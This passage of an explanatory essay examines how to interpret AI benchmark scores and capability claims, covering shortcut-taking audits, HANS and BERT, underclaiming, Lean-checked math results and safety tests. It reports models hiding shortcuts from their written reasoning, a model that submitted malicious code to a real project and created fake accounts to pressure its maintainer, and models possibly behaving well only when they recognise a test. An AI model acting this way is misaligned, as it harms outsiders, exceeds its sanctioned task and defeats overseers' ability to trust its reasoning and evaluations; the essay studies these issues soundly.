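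| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 loses 21% of its right answers, which lowers its score from 48.1 to 38.0 (48.1 × (1 − 0.21)). Kimi-K3 loses only 11%, so it overtakes GPT-5.5. But with about 320 answers per model, GPT-5.5's original lead is about four problems and Kimi-K3's adjusted lead is about twelve. Chance could account for much of either lead.

The highest and lowest figures in the flagged column also need care. GPT-4.1, which the researchers included as a deliberately weak model, had only about 32 right answers. Gemini was one of the judges, so flagging its solutions took both remaining votes, which can only have lowered its figure. The researchers work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen3.7-Max, so they were grading their employer's product against its competitors. There is no obvious sign of favouritism, as Qwen ranks fourth of the eleven models both before and after the adjustment.

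### Forbidding the shortcuts

If models can solve these problems properly and take shortcuts only for convenience, telling them not to take shortcuts should hurt their performance only a little. Ren and colleagues tested this on the three models from the judging panel, using four versions of the instruction. The strictest version required the model to name its method in advance and mark each key step as derived or guessed. All four versions allowed the model to decline to answer.

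Under the strictest version, the share of solutions flagged fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The models declined 22.5% of the problems, whereas before they had declined none. The adjusted score fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, and the researchers conclude that much of the lost accuracy had not come from real reasoning.

That is broadly right, but a fall in the adjusted score accounts for 3.4 of the 8.2 points lost. About 40% of the loss was therefore in answers that the judges considered clean, so the instruction also kept the models from solving problems they could otherwise solve. With a milder version that allowed systematic search where a problem needed it, accuracy fell by only 1.7 points and the adjusted score rose slightly, to 35.1%.

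On competition mathematics, one version raised the adjusted score from 51.9% to 56.2%. The models seem to have sometimes taken shortcuts when they could have given a derivation.

### Is it a lower bound?

The judges agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the labeled solutions. Labeling every solution clean would have produced 65% agreement. The judges missed 40 of the 103 solutions that experts considered hacked (39%) and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 clean ones (17%). Because the judges made more misses than false flags, Ren and colleagues describe all their rates as lower bounds.

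This doesn't follow for every model, because the balance depends on how common hacking is. Suppose that a share *t* of a model's solutions are really hacked and that the judges make errors at the same rates as before. They will then flag

0.61*t* + 0.17(1 − *t*),

which is more than *t* whenever *t* is below about 0.30. If the true rate were 10%, the judges would report about 21%. GPT-5.5's overall flag rate of 22.0% would correspond to a true rate of only about 12%.

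But these error rates can't apply to every set of solutions. A judge that wrongly flags 17% of clean solutions would flag at least 17% of any set, yet the panel flagged 12.3% of Kimi-K3's solutions and 2.2% of those to easy problems. One reason is that the researchers deliberately filled the expert sample with solutions that an earlier judge had flagged, so the clean ones in it probably looked more suspicious than most.

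The paper corrects for this using the earlier judge, which had flagged about 13% of the three panel models' physics solutions. Experts found hacks in 54% of the flagged solutions they sampled and 17% of the unflagged ones, so the corrected rate is 0.54 × 13% + 0.17 × 87%, or about 22%. The estimates for mathematics and chemistry also went up.

This is a good argument that the true rates are higher for those three models on hard problems. But applying the same correction to the easy problems would mean that about a fifth of the unflagged textbook solutions were hacked, which is hard to believe. The published rates for GPT-5.5, Kimi-K3 and the other models whose work the experts never saw could be too low or too high.

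### When the written reasoning is misleading

An audit like this also depends on what the models write down. In one solution, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The AI judge accepted the claim, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867. A model could also guess an answer and then write a plausible derivation that might contain no errors.

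In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) created such cases by giving two small models mathematics problems with a hint stating what a Stanford professor thought the answer was. They counted a solution as a shortcut if the model was right with the hint and wrong without it. GPT-4o detected these shortcuts from the written reasoning with F1 scores of 0.64 and 0.63. Measuring how early each model settled on its answer worked better, with scores of 0.73 and 0.75, but requires access to the model's internal probabilities.

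Training can make the problem worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone judging the model only by its written reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

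## What the reason for success adds to a claim about capability

A test score describes how a model did on a particular set of items. A capability claim is a statement that the model has, or lacks, an ability that reaches beyond those items, so it needs an argument as well as a score. The favourable argument usually goes like this:

1. The model scores high on the test.
2. A high score on the test requires the ability.
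3. Therefore the model has the ability.

Finding that a model used a shortcut doesn't change its score. BERT labeled 84% of MNLI's test pairs correctly, but it also labeled nearly every HANS pair an entailment, so a model can score 84% on MNLI without working out who did what to whom. Since the test doesn't require this ability, the score doesn't support the conclusion that BERT has it, although that conclusion could still be true.

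Few people mean "requires" strictly. They mean that a model without the ability would be unlikely to score so high, and Bayes' rule turns this into a quantity:

odds of ability after the score = odds before × P(high score | ability) / P(high score | no ability).

The fraction is large if only a model with the ability could plausibly get the score, which makes the score strong evidence of the ability. When an available shortcut produces the same score, the fraction is close to 1 and the score is little evidence either way.

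### Construct validity

Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is named for. Geirhos and colleagues ask whether this is true of ImageNet, the standard collection of labeled photographs. Its makers intended it to measure object recognition, but the networks of the time seemed to rely mostly on patches of texture. Geirhos and colleagues point out that nobody cares about reproducing the labels of a fixed set of pictures for its own sake, since a lookup table could do that.

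A test can also be valid for people and not for models. *The Case for Model Science* (Biecek, Longo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts claims that language models can pass the bar exam with a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues, in which GPT-4 made up answers to 58% of checkable questions about federal court cases. Those figures are old, but the contrast still illustrates the problem. A person who knows enough law to pass the exam rarely invents cases, so the exam doesn't need to test for it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) argues more generally that psychological tests depend on assumptions about how humans work, which may not hold for language models.

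Biecek and colleagues conclude that researchers should study models and not only benchmark them. They want long investigations of single models, like Brenda Milner's fifty-year study of one patient's memory, and shared catalogues of findings. Their claim that benchmarks show whether a model performs but not why is too sweeping. Most benchmarks don't attempt to explain a model's answers, but HANS is a benchmark that helped explain BERT's.

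### Morgan's Canon

In 1903 the psychologist Lloyd Morgan advised against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process when a lower one explains it fairly well. Geirhos and colleagues propose a "Morgan's Canon for machine learning", under which researchers shouldn't credit a model with a high-level ability if shortcut learning is an adequate explanation. They accept that networks can acquire high-level abilities, but object to the habit of inferring an ability from performance on a dataset.

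A shortcut adequately explains a score only if someone can name it and show that it would produce that score. The word-overlap rule explains BERT's answers on HANS quite well, but it applies to too few MNLI pairs to explain most of BERT's 84% accuracy on MNLI. Saying that there must be some shortcut doesn't explain the score, because that claim would fit any result.

Millière and Rathkopf object to one-sided scepticism. One error they describe is "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model which matches people by a different method must lack the real ability. In their example, a model that has memorised a huge table of sums can't add, but one that has learned a general procedure can, even if no human adds that way.

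Both papers judge a method by how widely it works, so they are closer on this point than they sound. They differ over what to believe when the tests so far can't separate a shortcut from the ability. Morgan's Canon favours the shortcut, while Millière and Rathkopf quote the philosopher Elliott Sober: "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism". Their answer seems better, because the canon is a good reason to run another test but a poor substitute for the result.

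The standard of comparison can be biased too. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's word for measuring nonhumans against an inflated idea of human ability. One form of it is to expect near-perfect accuracy from a model while excusing people's mistakes. On HANS, for example, GPT-4o got 82% and the crowd workers got 76%, so GPT-4o's score doesn't by itself prove that it can't do inference. The comparison is rough, and the pattern of errors matters as well as their number.

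### When a model fails

The dismissive argument has the same form: the model scores low, a model with the ability would score high, and therefore the model lacks the ability. Here, too, the second premise can be false. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what someone actually does. The two can differ, as when a student does well by cheating or a competent student panics and does badly. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply this distinction to language models almost entirely to discount successes, although models can also be "wrong for the wrong reasons".

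In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in deeply nested sentences. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt in 2023, the models did as well as the people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences. So the original gap was at least partly due to the difference in preparation.

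How a model is tested can also hide an ability. Hu and Frank (2024) compared two ways of testing whether a model can recognise that "every child has studied" is better English than "every child have studied". One was to ask the model which sentence was better, and the other was to check which sentence it gave the higher probability. The results differed, and the probabilities often showed more knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model that can't answer a test in the required format may still favour the right answer in its probabilities.

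Lack of computation can have the same effect. One experimental model repeats an internal step as many times as the researchers choose. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". With few repetitions it preferred "jars", but with more repetitions and no retraining it preferred "glow sticks".

Someone can always blame a model's failure on something other than a missing ability, so such explanations can become excuses. A useful check is whether removing the supposed obstacle restores the performance. For example, Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models matched average human performance on puzzles that require applying a change in one string of letters to another string. Lewis and Mitchell found that scores fell when they shuffled the alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked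 a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version also required counting positions, which the models did badly. If they are right, giving a model a tool for counting should bring the score back up, and if the score stays low, trouble with counting doesn't explain the drop.

BERT's score of 0% on subject-object swaps needs equally careful interpretation. McCoy and colleagues noted that other tests suggested BERT could tell subjects from objects. The failure therefore supports only the narrow claim that this copy of BERT, after training on MNLI, didn't use that distinction when judging entailment.

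### Underclaiming

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argued that language researchers had become so wary of hype that they often described systems as less capable than they were. He objected to how people later cited negative results, not to the results themselves, and he listed the HANS paper among the findings that exposed overly positive claims.

His main example is a 2017 paper by Jia and Liang, who added distracting sentences to the passages in a reading test. The best system's F1 score fell from 81 to 39 on one version of the altered test and to 50 on another. By 2019, a newer model scored 69 and 77 on the same two versions, roughly halving the gap to a perfect score. Yet papers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about current systems. One was a prize-winning 2020 paper by Tal Linzen, a co-author of the HANS paper.

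Bowman also sampled ten papers from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT. A reader of that literature would have compared the successes of the newest models with the weaknesses of models several years older. Newer models could perform much better than older ones. On one test of common sense, BERT scored slightly below chance and its successor DeBERTa scored 96%.

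Test sets made of a model's own errors are also a problem. To build one, researchers ask people to write questions while a model answers, and keep the questions it gets wrong. A model that is right 99% of the time still scores 0% on a set drawn from the other 1%. Good and bad models are equally certain to score zero on their own errors, so the score is no evidence about ability. Similar models will also tend to score low. Even a careful person could get 0% if the set consisted of questions on which reasonable people disagree.

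Bowman proposed that anyone reporting a failure should state:

- what kind of model failed
- whether it is much less capable than the best current models
- whether someone set up the test to trick that model or one like it.

He deliberately proposed no matching rule for successes. Developers are likely to repeat a success with the next generation of models, but nobody has the same reason to repeat a failure.

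The first two items apply fully to citations of HANS. BERT was among the best models available when McCoy and colleagues tested it, so their report was fair. Citing the same numbers as evidence that "language models just match words" was already doubtful by 2023 and is indefensible now. The numbers also don't show that today's best models would pass.

The objection to test sets made of a model's errors mostly does not apply to HANS. McCoy and colleagues had studied one of the thirty sentence types in a pilot, but they built the items from templates and not from BERT's mistakes, so a model that handled grammar properly could have scored 100%. Anyone who cites the scores should mention that HANS was designed to make word-matching models fail, so the scores don't estimate how often BERT would go wrong on ordinary text.

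Bowman regrets that researchers spend so long on old models, whereas Biecek and colleagues regret that researchers drop a model once a better one appears, even while millions of people still use it. Both complaints are reasonable. A weakness of a two-year-old model matters to its users, and it is misleading only when someone presents it as a limit of AI in general.

### Results that can be checked directly

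The reason for a model's success matters more for some conclusions than for others. If the claim is only that a particular answer is correct, and there is a conclusive way to check it, the reason makes no difference.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. About 45% of the papers included proof code that a computer can check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026). Lean is a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. If it accepts a proof, the theorem is true, whether the model found the proof by deep insight, a lucky guess or a trick that would work nowhere else. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the problem they had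 in mind, but they don't need to examine the model to do so.

TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) adds that OpenAI sorted the papers into 372 groups and had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group stands for one problem, the model produced something worth releasing on about 9% of them. This rate matters a great deal for the claim that the model can solve research problems, because 372 successes in 400 attempts would be much stronger evidence for it. The rate has no bearing on whether any of the proofs is correct.

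The other 91% of the problems weren't necessarily beyond the model. Most of the published results took an average of about three hours of computing on the scale of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and a longer run or a second prompt might have solved more. The 9% figure also isn't a forecast for mathematics as a whole, unless the 4,000 problems resemble the ones people will ask about next.

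### Forecasts

For a forecast about new tasks, the reason for success matters much more, because the mix of items may change.

BERT's results allow a rough calculation. On HANS, it got about 97% of the entailments and 12% of the non-entailments right. Suppose that these rates held for any pair in which all the words match, and that a share *q* of such pairs were true entailments. BERT's accuracy on them would be

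0.97*q* + 0.12(1 − *q*).

In MNLI's training set, *q* is about 0.89, which gives an accuracy of 88%. The same model's accuracy falls to 55% at *q* = 0.5, as in HANS, and would be 29% at *q* = 0.2. Someone who knew about the word matching could predict this fall from the new value of *q*, which would not be possible from the 88% alone.

The same reasoning applies to the mathematics model. If its successes came mostly from a technique that suits one kind of problem, its success rate should drop in fields where that technique is useless. If they came from several unrelated techniques, the rate is more likely to carry over to other fields. The model's correct proofs are good evidence of where its successes came from, because mathematicians can read them and see which techniques it used.

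### Claims of safety

A claim that a model is safe depends most heavily on why it passed a test, because the model may be able to recognise the test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says the attack caused no real-world harm.

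Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated tools. Just before the attack, they edited Mythos 5's summary of its own work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still attacked in every run. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Yet when they asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person, so it would have scored well on a safety test made up of questions.

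The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, counting how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning for holding back | Attacked in replays of the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles | yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful | excluded |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles | yes |
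| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful | yes |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful | yes |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful | yes |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful | no |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles | yes |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same perfect score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked difficult. Its score therefore gives little assurance that it would hold back when an attack is easy, and it often attacked in the replays. The models' written reasons are not a reliable guide either, since Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly cited scope or harm and also attacked in the replays. The replays began with an attack already under way, which may have made stopping harder.

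Opus 5.5 looks best on every measure, but its reasoning showed more awareness that the exercise might be a test of its conduct. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2% of the scenarios, while Anthropic's later models mentioned it far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say with confidence whether the later models have better values or are better at spotting a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this.

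"Behave well when it looks like a test" would be an unusually damaging shortcut because it gives the right answer on every test the model recognises but can fail everywhere else. Adding more recognisable tests would therefore never expose it. The results don't show that Opus 5.5 follows this rule, and the model might behave just as well if it didn't suspect a test. To find out, researchers would need scenarios that the model takes for real work.

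Suspecting a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, so it might have attacked less if it had believed the targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour in a suspected simulation as important evidence. That seems right, because Mythos 5 attacked a real person while describing that person as simulated.

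### Questions to ask about a capability claim

- Is the claim about one result, about new tasks or about safety?
- How many attempts did the model make, and who chose the problems?
- What simpler rule would give the same score, and has anyone tried items on which that rule gives a different answer?
- How do the conditions of use differ from those of the test?
- If the model failed, how does it compare with current models, and did someone pick the items because a similar model got them wrong?
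- Did anything other than a missing ability stand in the model's way, and did removing it help?
- Could the model tell that it was being tested, and would that have changed what it did?
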